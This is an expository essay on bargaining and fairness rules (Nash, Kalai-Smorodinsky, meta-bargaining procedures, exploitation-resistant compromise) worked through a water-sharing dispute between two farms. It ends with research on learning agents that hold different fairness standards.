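Equal gains, equal loss and the largest total all depend on how Ana's benefit is compared with Ben's, but Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule do not. If Ana's euros count for half as much, both farms' best cases are worth 50, and Ana's and Ben's rules give the same answer. That match is a coincidence, but it shows how much of their quarrel depends on a unit neither has mentioned. Some people will find the equal-gains result perverse because it gives Ana more money when money does less for her. They probably care about equal money rather than equal benefit, and the mediator should find out which.

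Economists usually measure a person's preferences by offering them gambles and building a scale from their choices. Such a scale can show that Ana values one schedule halfway between two others. But its zero and unit are arbitrary, so comparing it with Ben's scale can't show that she values a schedule twice as much as he does. A mediator with only such scales can apply Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but not the other three.

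Scale invariance also has a moral case. Rachmilevitch interprets it as a principle of justice, that nobody should get a bigger share just because the other party is willing to pay less. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* replies that Nash's rule still compares two people, because it balances a percentage change in one person's gain against a percentage change in the other's. That comparison is arguably less relevant than a comparison of their needs. The article also questions whether Nash's rule should, other things being equal, give less to the more risk-averse party, since it is hard to see why a cautious person should deserve less water.

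When people can see the money at stake, they seem to bargain over it rather than over abstract scales. *On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) reports experiments that varied the scales and what each bargainer knew about the other. Shifting a scale's zero generally made little difference to the agreements, but changing its unit did, except when the relevant information was private. This gives some support to calculating in euros when both farms can see each other's accounts, as long as the mediator states the assumption and asks whether both accept it.

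One of Rachmilevitch's results bears directly on Ana and Ben. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule for two parties that never gives either of them less than the lower of what equal gains and equal loss would award. Its (57.1, 28.6) lies between Ben's (40, 40) and Ana's (70, 20). It also comes out the same whether people count what they gain or what they give up, since a farm that gets 57.1% of its best case sacrifices 42.9% of it. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* calls this kind of agreement perspective invariance, and reports that Nash's rule lacks it. These are good reasons to put the rule in front of Ana and Ben. They don't oblige either of them to accept it. (Procedures for combining two rules are a separate matter.)

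### What the mediator's inputs decide

Someone has to supply the list of options and the pair of fallbacks that every rule uses. Small changes in these inputs can change the award as much as switching rules can.

Suppose a neighbour offers Ana water worth 20 if the talks fail. She can't use both this water and the shared source.

| Rule | Ana's fallback is 0 | Ana's fallback is 20 |
|---|---|---|
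| Equal gains | 40, 40 | 52, 32 |
| Nash | 50, 33.3 | 60, 26.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 57.1, 28.6 | 63.4, 24.4 |
| Equal loss | 70, 20 | 73, 18 |
| Largest total | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Ana's award rises by 12 under Ben's own rule and by 10 under Nash's, even though the shared source yields no more than before and she will never use her neighbour's water if the talks succeed. The equal-loss award changes only because Ben's best case falls to 45, the most he can get from a deal that leaves Ana with at least 20. The mediator should therefore check a claimed fallback with particular care. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) found that people respond less than the theory predicts to both their own fallback and their opponent's, and that concern for the other person could explain this. Ana might well feel awkward about claiming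 the full 12.

Leaving out an option can change the award too. If nobody had thought of the (40, 40) schedule, the frontier would be a straight line from (0, 50) to (100, 0), and Nash's rule would give (50, 25). Ben would lose 8.3 without knowing it. An omission can also benefit one side. The earlier table shows that, under four of the five rules, Ben has a reason to keep quiet about the schedule Ana likes best. Under equal loss or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, even a schedule nobody would choose can change the award by raising someone's best case, so the mediator has to check that the extreme options are possible.

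The farm example's biggest omission is payment between the farms, which it forbids. If Ana could pay Ben, they could run her favourite schedule every season and split the 100 however they liked. The problem would then be symmetric, so the first four rules would all give (50, 50), and the largest total would be compatible with that split. Nash's paper noted that bargainers with a common currency end up with equal money profits. A mediator should ask early whether such a ban is necessary. Ana may not welcome the question, since her rule gives her 70 under the ban.

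Misreporting can also change the result. If Ana claims that her favourite schedule is worth 120 when it is worth 100, equal loss selects a mix of seasons that is really worth (75, 16.7), and Nash's rule selects one really worth (55, 30). Doubling all her figures would not help her under Nash's rule, because the rule is scale invariant. Under equal gains, she would do better to understate them. If she halved every figure and Ben believed her, she would get 57.1 instead of 40.

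People can misreport their attitudes to risk as well as amounts. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation between the European Union and a country applying to join it over the country's tariff on European goods, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. Under Nash's rule, the tariff is a half if both sides report that they are neutral about risk, and a third if the country instead reports a particular degree of caution. Each side therefore does best to claim to be neutral about risk, whatever the other does. The possibility of such misreporting counts against asking Ana for a single number and trusting it.

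A fallback can be accurate and still be unjust. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics describe two siblings who must share an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight over it, they waste seven on costs such as lawyers. The sibling with the more influential lawyer gets two, and the other gets one. Nash's rule starts from those fallbacks and equally splits the seven saved by not fighting, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the stronger sibling can hold out for two thirds of the whole, about 6.7, because the siblings could also fight over the remaining seven, and then over what was left after that.

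The *Stanford Encyclopedia* raises the same problem as an objection to using bargaining theory as a theory of justice. If fallbacks reflect how strong each side would be without any rules, the theory leaves very little room for helping the weak. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* borrows an example from Amartya Sen, in which workers accept terrible wages because their alternative is starvation. A deal can leave both sides better off than their fallbacks, split the gain evenly, and still be exploitative.

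Threats make this problem worse. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that when each side chooses its fallback to strengthen its position, Nash's rule can leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests without bargaining. If Ana's 20 comes from a threat to divert a stream that Ben already uses, the mediator could instead use what each farm would have if both left the stream alone as the fallbacks. Choosing that baseline is a moral decision, and Ana and Ben need to agree on it as much as on the rule.

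### What gains leave out

Each of the five rules gives the same result for any two disputes with the same possible payoffs and disagreement point, whatever the disputes are about. Economists call this property welfarism. Critics such as the economist John Roemer think payoffs alone carry too little information to settle what is just.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates the objection with a prize that only one of two people can have. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both recommend a fair coin toss, whether the prize is one dollar for either of them or one dollar for the first person and ten for the second. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives a case about what people deserve. Two people with identical preferences are on holiday in Greece, and one finds a $100 bill that only the other, who has her passport with her, can exchange. Nash's rule splits the money equally, though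 both may well think that the finder deserves more. A real Ben might have spent ten years maintaining the channel that carries the water, might hold an old right to the water, or might need it for his family to drink. These facts would affect (40, 40) and (100, 0) only if they changed what the farms would gain.

One reply is that the theory doesn't need payoffs. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) restates Nash's axioms for divisions of actual goods and recovers Nash's result by adding an axiom that preferences about impossible options should not matter. The same approach works for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule only if the parties may be bargaining over several goods. This is useful mathematics, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint, because Nash's rule still divides the money without regard to who found it.

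Roemer himself was more pessimistic. According to *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of one of his books, he thought that once a theory takes account of what the goods are for, no short list of appealing axioms will lead to a single answer. *Equality of Resources and Equality*, a response to Roemer, argues that some of the axioms he offered as a description of equality of resources are principles that only a welfarist would accept. A mediator could make the same mistake by adopting an axiom that sounds harmless but rules out need or desert.

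The more practical reply is to account for the missing considerations before calculating. A right can rule out options. For example, if Ben's family needs a minimum amount of drinking water, the mediator can exclude every schedule that provides less. A past wrong can change the fallbacks. Thomson describes a branch of the theory that adds each party's claim to the problem. Nash's rule also has a weighted version, which Kıbrıs presents as a way to represent unequal bargaining power. A mediator could instead use the weights to represent what each party deserves. If Ana's gain gets twice the weight of Ben's, the award is (66.7, 22.2).

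That helps only as far as the parties agree about the adjustments. Nash's axioms don't determine how much ten years of maintenance should count. If Ana thinks it counts for nothing and Ben thinks it counts for a lot, they now disagree about a weight instead of a rule. So the objection seems to be a good reason not to call any of the five awards the just one. It is a much weaker objection to a mediator telling Ana what her own standard implies, given figures she and Ben have both accepted.

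### Axioms as questions for the parties

Kapeller and Steinerberger describe the idea behind Nash's method as listing the properties of an acceptable solution rather than defending a particular outcome. This suits mediation because Ana and Ben can each give a view on a general property, and may not have worked out beforehand which answer would benefit them. If they argue only about the outcome, they can keep repeating "70" and "40" without making progress.

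The mediator could start by asking, "Suppose you had known only the first two schedules, and then found the one that is best for Ana. Could it be fair for Ben to end up with less than before?" Under Ana's rule, Ben drops from 42 to 20. If she thinks that is wrong in principle, and accepts the other conditions in Kalai's proof, then equal gains is the only rule she can consistently hold. She may well answer that the drop is fair because the discovery shows how much she had been giving up, and Ben would then at least have heard her actual reason.

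The mediator could ask a second question, about lost options: "Suppose Ben's favourite schedule had been worth 66.7, and you had reached a deal, and then that schedule turned out to be impossible. Should you reopen the deal?" Losing the schedule doesn't change the award under Ben's rule, but it moves the award from (60, 26.7) to (70, 20) under Ana's. If Ben thinks losing his best schedule should affect the deal, he believes that best cases matter, so equal gains is not quite his view. The mediator could show him the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

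Neither party has to accept an axiom. Kıbrıs notes that an axiom may be desirable in one application but not another, and Ana can reasonably decide that she is surer of the outcome than of the general property. People may also accept several properties that no single rule can satisfy together, and will then need time to decide which to give up. The mediator's choice of questions also matters, because if it asked only about newly discovered schedules, it would be arguing Ben's case for him.

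So the mediator should ask Ben a hard question too. Suppose Ana's favourite schedule were worth 1,000 instead of 100. Equal gains would give each farm 47.6, even though every thousand euros Ben gave up would bring Ana another twenty thousand. If he would still refuse to move, he holds his principle very firmly. If he would give something up at twenty to one, the mediator can ask at what rate he would stop. In the actual dispute, each thousand he gives up brings Ana fifteen hundred.

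## Choosing between two standards when neither party gives way

Suppose Ana and Ben have answered the mediator's questions and seen all the figures, but still disagree about what is fair. Ana favors equal loss, which gives (70, 20), and Ben favors equal gains, which gives (40, 40). The mediator can't show that either is wrong, but it can offer a procedure that takes both rules and produces one schedule.

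*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986) introduced what economists call meta-bargaining, in which each party submits a rule for determining the award instead of a number. The mediator can then reapply both rules after removing an option or improving what the parties get without a deal. The new awards may be closer together, even if the first two were far apart.

None of these procedures is neutral between Ana and Ben. Depending on which they use, they can end up at (55, 30), at Ben's (40, 40) or at Ana's (70, 20), and a mediator could propose any of the procedures in good faith.

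### Two procedures for the same dispute

Ana gets 70 under her own rule and 40 under Ben's. Ben gets at least 20 under both rules. The mediator can guarantee Ana 40 and Ben 20, and let them bargain only over the rest.

That point becomes the new fallback, and both rules apply again. Equal gains now gives (52, 32), which is 12 more for each farm than the new fallback. Ana's best case is now 70 and Ben's is 40, so equal loss gives (58, 28), which leaves each of them 12 short. Under either rule, Ana gets at least 52 and Ben at least 28, so (52, 28) becomes the next fallback. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes a procedure of this type, which improves the fallback at each stage until it reaches the Pareto frontier.

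Van Damme's procedure keeps the fallback fixed and removes possible agreements. Ana's rule gives her 70 and Ben's gives him 40, so the procedure removes every agreement that would give Ana more than 70 or Ben more than 40. Equal gains still picks (40, 40). But Ana's best case has dropped from 100 to 70 and Ben's from 50 to 40, so equal loss now picks (58, 28). The procedure then removes every agreement that would give Ana more than 58, which lowers her best case again.

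| Round | Guarantee procedure: new fallback (Ana, Ben) | Van Damme's procedure: claims (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 20 | 70, 40 |
| 2 | 52, 28 | 58, 40 |
| 3 | 54.4, 29.6 | 50.8, 40 |
| 4 | 54.9, 29.9 | 46.5, 40 |
| Limit | 55, 30 | 40, 40 |

The guarantee procedure ends with one season in four on Ana's favourite schedule and the rest on (40, 40). Compared with what each would get under their own rule, Ana gives up 15 and Ben 10. Under van Damme's procedure, Ana gives up 30 and Ben nothing.

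### Why each procedure favours certain rules

Ben wins under van Damme's procedure because his equal-gains rule satisfies Nash's independence axiom, which means that removing options the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice. The procedure removes only such options, so his claim never falls. Ana's rule measures how much each farm gives up from its best case, so her claim falls whenever her best case does.

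Ana has a good objection to this. Her whole reason for claiming 70 was that 100 was possible, so a procedure that removes that possibility because she didn't ask for 100 also removes her argument.

The guarantee procedure is biased too, in favor of rules that ignore fallbacks. Suppose Ana believed in the largest total, which gives (100, 0). The first guarantee is then (40, 0). Her rule still gives (100, 0), but equal gains now gives (64, 24), so the next guarantee is (64, 0). The one after that is (78.4, 0), and this continues until Ana has 100 and Ben has nothing. A mediator would need to check where the procedure leads before recommending it as the gentler of the two.

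The same problem is starker with debts. *Noncooperative justifications for old bankruptcy rules* (Jiménez Gómez, 2010) builds on work by Chun and Herrero that applied van Damme's approach to estates too small to pay everyone. Its two procedures, unanimous concessions and diminishing claims, closely resemble the two above. In the earlier example, the dead man owed Clara 100 and David 60 and left 120. Suppose Clara supports equal losses, which gives (80, 40), and David supports equal awards, which gives (60, 60).

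Unanimous concessions first pays out what both rules grant, 60 to Clara and 40 to David. That leaves 20 in the estate, with 40 still owed to Clara and 20 to David. Equal losses would give Clara all of the 20, and equal awards would give them 10 each, so Clara gets another 10 and David gets no more. Further rounds bring the totals to 80 for Clara and 40 for David, which is Clara's answer.

The diminishing claims procedure instead reduces each claim to the most that either rule awards, which is 80 for Clara and 60 for David. The equal losses rule then gives (70, 50), so Clara's claim drops to 70, and the rounds end at (60, 60), which is David's answer. Each creditor wins completely under one of the two procedures, so a mediator that picked a procedure without saying so would have decided the case.

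### What van Damme proved about Nash's rule

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Van Damme asked which rule a self-interested party would submit. Each party may choose any rule that is efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. (A rule is risk sensitive if a party never loses when the other becomes more cautious about risk.) Van Damme proved that only Nash's rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both parties submit it, neither can do better by switching to another permitted rule.

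The farm example shows why. Suppose Ben submits Nash's rule, which gives him 33.3, and Ana submits the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives her 57.1. Nash's rule satisfies independence, so Ben's claim stays at 33.3 in every round. Ana's claim falls to 53.3, then 51.6, and approaches 50, the amount Nash's rule gives her.

The theorem doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, so it doesn't make Nash's rule the neutral answer for them. Van Damme's class excludes both of the rules they believe are fair, because neither equal gains nor equal loss is scale invariant. The procedure also depends on this restriction. If Ben submitted equal gains and Ana submitted Nash's rule, both rules would satisfy independence, but their claims would stay at 40 and 50, which are incompatible, however many rounds they went through.

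Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the restriction. Any number of parties may submit any bargaining solution, and Nash's rule still results. This is an improvement, but it uses a different game from van Damme's, and other games support other rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a mechanism of Chun's so that only the egalitarian solution, Ben's rule, is an equilibrium in every problem. A later paper by Elisabeth Naeve-Steinweg is titled *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*. A designer who favours a particular rule can probably find a procedure that supports it.

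There is also the question of what an equilibrium tells people like Ana and Ben. It describes parties who pick a rule for what it will pay them. Ana and Ben picked theirs because they think them fair, and "you would have done better to submit Nash's rule" is not a reason to think Nash's rule fair. (How a mediator should deal with parties who do submit rules for what they pay is a separate question.)

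Van Damme's procedure can also waste water. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that it fails Pareto-optimality. Suppose the farmers held each other's views, so that Ana argued for equal gains and Ben for equal loss. Ana would claim only 40 and Ben only 20. Removing everything above those claims leaves (40, 20) as the best remaining agreement, although (52, 32) would have given both farmers more. Two farmers whose principles favoured each other would therefore do worse than two whose principles favoured themselves. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified mechanism that keeps van Damme's conclusion about Nash's rule. The guarantee procedure avoids this defect because it takes the lower award for each farm regardless of who argued for which rule, so it still reaches (55, 30).

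The approach closest to Ana and Ben's situation is in *A Mechanism For Meta-Bargaining Problems*, where Peris Ferrando, Subiza and Marco (1995) look for a procedure that leads to a compromise between two parties with their own notions of a just outcome. They justify the procedure with axioms, much as Nash justified his rule, and these axioms describe how to treat two opinions about fairness. The same economists later proposed a mechanism called Unanimous-Concession. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) show that it produces Nash's solution when the parties hold "dual egalitarian criteria". Nash's rule can therefore be a compromise between two people who don't believe in it, which seems a better reason to use it in mediation than the equilibrium result.

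### Averaging, tossing a coin and taking turns

Most people would probably suggest a simpler method, such as averaging the two awards. The average of (70, 20) and (40, 40) is (55, 30), the same as the guarantee procedure gives. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the awards, or following Ana's rule one year and Ben's the next, also gives the farms those amounts on average.

Averaging works this well only because both awards lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier. Suppose the farms had another workable schedule, worth (60, 33). Equal gains would still give (40, 40), but equal loss would give (72.6, 22.6), and the average would be (56.3, 31.3). Ben could then get 34.3 without Ana getting any less. The guarantee procedure would reach (58.5, 33.5), which is better for both of them than the average. A mediator that averages should therefore check whether one party could gain without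 the other losing.

Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, deals with the waste by having the parties bargain in steps. The average becomes the next fallback, and the parties apply their rules again. But whatever the other party does, a self-interested party does best by abandoning its real standard and submitting its dictatorial rule, which gives it everything and leaves the other at the fallback. If both farmers did so, the first average would be (50, 25). From there, Ana could get at most 62.5 and Ben at most 33.3, so the second average would be (56.3, 29.2), which is on the frontier. Economists call this outcome the discrete Raiffa solution. Here it is close to what the farmers would have got by submitting their real standards, but in other disputes it may not be.

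Averaging also rewards extreme principles, even sincere ones. If Ana believed in the largest total instead of equal losses, the average of her (100, 0) and Ben's (40, 40) would be (70, 20), which is her full equal-loss award. The impartiality test wouldn't rule out her standard, since the largest total is impartial. The mediator could ask the parties to agree beforehand that no standard may leave someone with nothing, but that is a substantive claim about fairness, and a sincere believer in the largest total would reject it.

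A coin toss works when nobody can divide or average the thing in dispute, and the loser can't complain that the mediator took a side. In Stastny and colleagues' game with outcomes worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), Nash's rule recommends a fair toss.

Both farmers gain more on average from tossing a coin between what they think is fair than between what they want. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* bases a theory of bargaining on choosing one person at random to act as dictator, as long as the others are willing to take part. For the farms, this means a toss between (100, 0) and (0, 50), which is worth (50, 25) on average. A toss between the two fairness standards is worth (55, 30).

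After a coin toss, one farmer has to live under a standard that he or she thinks is unfair, perhaps for decades. A cautious farmer would also prefer a guaranteed 55 to an even chance of 70 or 40.

Taking turns avoids both problems if the dispute lasts long enough. In Ana's years, half the seasons use her favourite schedule, and in Ben's years none do. Neither has to pretend that a mixture of their principles is a principle. But Ben might sell his farm, or the source might dry up after the first year, and then whoever went first keeps the advantage. Taking turns also suits disputes of similar size. If a family used David's rule for the furniture and the next item was a house, David might well object to giving Clara her turn.

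### When the parties disagree about the procedure

Ana will prefer the guarantee procedure, which gives her 55, and Ben will prefer van Damme's, which gives him 40. They now disagree about which procedure to use, just as they disagreed about which standard to use. Stastny and colleagues allow for this in their account of AI agents, in which agents may also have different higher-order norms, which are norms for settling disagreements over norms.

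The mediator could average the results of the two procedures, which gives (47.5, 35). Ben might then reply that he never agreed to averaging either, and insist on (40, 40) again. Averaging that with the previous result gives (43.8, 37.5). Each time the mediator does this, Ana loses half of whatever she still had above 40. Using another method to settle a dispute about methods can therefore favour whichever party is slower to accept any method at all, even though it looks impartial.

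Perhaps a procedure could settle the matter by choosing itself. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025), part of a line of research on choosing procedures, cites work on "self-selective" and "self-stable" rules. People could use such a rule to choose among rules and still end up with the same one. We can try this with the farms by treating each procedure as a party's rule. If Ana and Ben use van Damme's procedure to decide between the two, the result is (40, 40), which is that procedure's own answer. If they use the guarantee procedure, the result is (46.7, 35.6), which was neither procedure's original answer.

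Van Damme's procedure wins by that test, but the test doesn't show that it is fair. A procedure that let Ben decide everything would also select itself. Self-selection shows that a procedure is stable, which doesn't address Ana's complaint.

A more promising approach is to ask each party for more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues tried this with AI agents in simulated games. Each agent had a set of standards and started by drawing one to follow. If it detected that the other agent was following a different standard rather than cheating, it drew again from its own set. In a repeated version of the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. Agents that each followed a single fixed standard did much worse when those standards differed.

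The mediator could similarly ask Ana and Ben privately for every standard they could accept as fair, and for their favorite. If the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is on both lists, they can settle at (57.1, 28.6) without any procedure for combining rules. In the same experiments, however, an agent open to two standards ends up following whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. If Ana lists four standards and Ben lists only equal gains, their lists can overlap only on equal gains, and Ana loses 30 by being open-minded.

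The regress has no general solution, but it needn't go on for long. People who disagree about a decision often agree on how to make it, and the mediator only needs one level at which Ana and Ben agree. If it finds none after a try or two, further levels are unlikely to help.

### Agreeing before the awards are known

People agree on a procedure more easily before they know whom it will favour. Ana and Ben could have chosen one when they first thought of sharing the source, before they had tested the soil or priced any schedules. A mediator who arrives later can recreate a little of that ignorance by applying the procedures to an invented dispute, such as Clara and David's, and asking each farmer which procedure they would want if they didn't know which creditor they would be.

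This kind of ignorance removes self-interest much better than it removes conviction. Ana would support equal loss whichever farm she owned. If she learns that a procedure tends to favour equal gains, she can object to it without knowing any of the figures, because she thinks it will lead to unfair results for somebody. She has more reason to agree if the procedure will cover many future disputes, since she might then accept some decisions that go against her principle in return for others that follow it.

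A third party can also set up a procedure while knowing very little. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, use the example of Caesar and Bibulus, joint consuls of Rome who disagreed bitterly about policy. Any compromise between them needs a common scale for comparing one man's gain with the other's loss, and money may not be available as that scale. So Echenique and Núñez score each policy once for each consul, by the fraction of all possible policies that he considers no better than it. The compromise is the policy whose lower score is highest.

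Echenique and Núñez describe a procedure they call the multimatum, in which one party offers a set of options. The other party may pick from that set, or reject it and offer another set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. The size requirement stops the second party from replying with a single option that suits only him. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under certain conditions, two parties who each look ahead and pursue their own preferences will end up exactly at a compromise. The mediator doesn't need to know those preferences.

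Suppose Ana and Ben use this procedure to decide what share of the seasons should follow Ana's favourite schedule, with (40, 40) in the rest. Ana might offer every plan with a share of a half or more. Ben's best choice from that set is a half. He gains nothing by refusing, because if he then offered every plan with a share of a half or less, Ana would choose a half. If Ana instead offered only shares of two thirds or more, Ben could reply with shares of a third or less, and she would end up with a third. Her best opening offer therefore leads to a half, which is worth (70, 20) and is Ana's answer.

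Ben could object that the list left out the plans that mix (40, 40) with his own favourite schedule. If the mediator adds those plans and gives them as much weight as the others, the middle of the list is (40, 40), which is what Ben asked for. Ana could reply that the impartiality test had already ruled out those plans because each gives her less than 40. Echenique and Núñez's mediator doesn't need to know what the parties want, but someone still has to decide which options to include and how much weight to give each. For these two farms, that decision is worth 30,000 euros to Ana and 20,000 to Ben. If they agree on a procedure in advance, they should agree on the list of options at the same time.

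## Protecting sincere parties from exaggerated fairness claims

Under both averaging and the guarantee procedure, Ana would get more if she falsely claimed to believe in the largest total instead of equal loss. The mediator can't easily object, because some people sincerely hold that view. A mediator that accommodates every sincere standard also rewards anyone who pretends to hold a more favourable one, but if it accommodates nobody, two honest farmers who disagree get no water.

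### Making each concession cost both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a way for two parties to compromise without rewarding exaggerated fairness claims. His example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting alone. If both defect in every round, they get (8, 8), which is the fallback. If both cooperate in every round, they get (12, 12), which the first player thinks is fair. If the second player offers to cooperate in only three rounds while the first cooperates in all four, the result is (9, 14). Both would gain over the fallback, but Yudkowsky thinks the first player should refuse, since otherwise everyone who can predict its behaviour will make it the same offer.

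Suppose the second player honestly thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If the first player accepts that, others have a reason to adopt the same view. If both insist on their own view, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky's compromise is an outcome such as (10, 11). The second player gets 11 but would have got 12 by accepting the first player's standard, so holding out for a different one leaves that player worse off. The first player gets 10 but would have got 11 by accepting the second player's standard. Each may still think the other unreasonable, but both do better than the fallback of 8.

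Each party lists the outcome it thinks fair, followed by concessions that are each worse for both sides than the last, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The parties settle where their lists meet. If the terms become too lopsided, a party stops and takes the fallback.

In this list, the party making the concessions loses two for every one the other side loses. The other side's loss can be small, but it can't be zero. To explain why, Yudkowsky imagines a population in which most people hold out for the fair outcome and a few give in to greedy claims. If people lost nothing by making greedy claims against the majority, everyone would have a reason to make them in the hope of meeting one of the few who give in. When two greedy people met, they would waste a great deal.

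The loss also has to be real. A seller who responds to a low bid by offering only half as many paperclips at that price does not penalise a buyer who can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalises the idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The players then choose an outcome from the overlap between their sets that no other outcome in the overlap would improve on for both. In one example, each player could get 1 if both always cooperated, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each 0.1 a player gives up from its 1.1, it insists that the other lose 0.01 from its 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each, so two players with only mildly selfish views lose almost a quarter of what they could have had.

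### Giving each party what the other thinks it deserves

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule: each party gets what the other thinks it should get. In Yudkowsky's example this gives (11, 12), which is better for both players than (10, 11). For the farms it gives Ana the 40 that Ben thinks she deserves and Ben the 20 that Ana thinks he deserves. To reach this result over ten seasons, the farms could run Ana's favourite schedule twice and the (40, 40) schedule five times, and leave the water unused three times. The guarantee procedure starts from the same point as Armstrong's rule and then improves on it.

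The table compares what happens if Ana is honest with what happens if she claims to believe in the largest total. Ben is honest in both cases. The last row uses the same one-tenth penalty as *Cooperative Oracles*.

| Procedure | Ana is honest | Ana exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 55, 30 | 70, 20 |
| Guarantee procedure | 55, 30 | 100, 0 |
| Armstrong's rule | 40, 20 | 40, 0 |
| Yudkowsky's rule | 37.7, 16.8 | no deal |

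Ana's claim has no effect on her own award under Armstrong's rule, but under Yudkowsky's even a modest exaggeration lowers it. If she says that (85, 10) is fair, she gets 36.5 instead of 37.7, although Ben does much worse and falls to 5.2.

The main objection to Armstrong's rule was that it gives people no reason to be honest either. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but prefer the other party to get less when their own payoff is unaffected. A pirate in Ana's position would claim the largest total and take away Ben's 20 without lowering her own payoff. She could also threaten to do this to make Ben change his view of fairness. Armstrong acknowledged that his rule leaves room for blackmail if the parties keep negotiating. Another reply was that every system has this weakness, even choosing a dictator at random.

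Even a tiny penalty stops pirates under Yudkowsky's rule, because it breaks the tie in their payoff. The same commenter called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation, and expected parties who could read each other's intentions perfectly to reduce the penalty almost to zero. With no penalty, Yudkowsky's rule is the same as Armstrong's.

A third suggestion was to accept the other side's terms only some of the time. A player who thinks (12, 12) is fair could accept (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise take the fallback. The other player then averages 12, so it gains nothing from its claim, and the first player averages 10.4. This works well when the standards are close. But to hold Ben to the 20 she thinks he deserves, Ana would have to reject his proposed (40, 40) half the time, and she would average only 20.

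All of these protections waste water, which leaves honest people worse off too. Under Armstrong's rule, two honest farmers end up 15 and 10 worse off than under averaging. They would soon notice and want to renegotiate.

### Learning agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues studied the same problem in AI agents. They represent a fairness standard as a welfare function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. One function adds up the payoffs, and another counts only the payoff of whoever is worse off. Two agents disagree about fairness if their developers trained them to maximise different functions.

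Their simplest test is a repeated game in which each player picks one of two moves every round. The players get (4, 1) if both pick the first move, (2, 2) if both pick the second, and nothing if their moves differ. Neither can gain from a mismatch, so a failure to cooperate can't result from cheating.

They also designed a game in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. The players must act together to pick up "cooperation" coins, which benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also act alone to pick up "disagreement" coins of their own colour. Taking only cooperation coins produces the largest total. A standard that also penalises inequality would let the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

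Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two existing methods. LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, trains an agent to account for how its opponent will learn. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to cooperate according to a chosen welfare function and to punish a partner that departs from it.

Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse with partners that had the same fairness standard and much worse with partners that had a different one. In the simpler asymmetric game, LOLA agents learned to cooperate well with their training partners, but different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from those runs clashed when paired. In the asymmetric coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook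 the other agent's standard for cheating and punished it.

The norm-adaptive agents described earlier, which can switch between standards, avoid that mistake by checking whether standards differ before they punish. The table shows results from the asymmetric coin game. A score of 1 means a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

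| Player 1's standard | Player 2: largest total | Player 2: total minus inequality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total minus inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement did severe harm in one direction (a score of 0.12) and almost none in the other (0.92). The second case was probably almost harmless because each player held the standard that favoured the other, so neither asked for anything the other would refuse. In the first case, making player 2 flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91.

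Stubborn partners can still exploit that flexibility. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to escape, and their argument applies to Ana and Ben. Suppose each standard is stable, meaning that if both farmers follow it, neither gains by switching to another strategy. Ana gets 40 when both follow Ben's standard, so she can't get more than 40 by insisting on her own against him. Ben gets 20 when both follow Ana's, so he can't get more than 20 by insisting on his. If both insist, they get at most (40, 20).

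Armstrong's rule gives exactly that, so it looks less wasteful than it did beside averaging. To do better against people who disagree, a strategy has to give in to them in a way they can exploit. The outcome can also be much worse than (40, 20). Stastny and colleagues describe strategies that work well between partners who agree but lead partners who disagree to punish each other forever.

As a partial remedy, Baumann proposes learning agents that estimate how cooperative a partner is and roughly match that level, instead of choosing between full cooperation and punishment. Like Yudkowsky's list of concessions, this allows cooperation to continue despite a small difference in standards.

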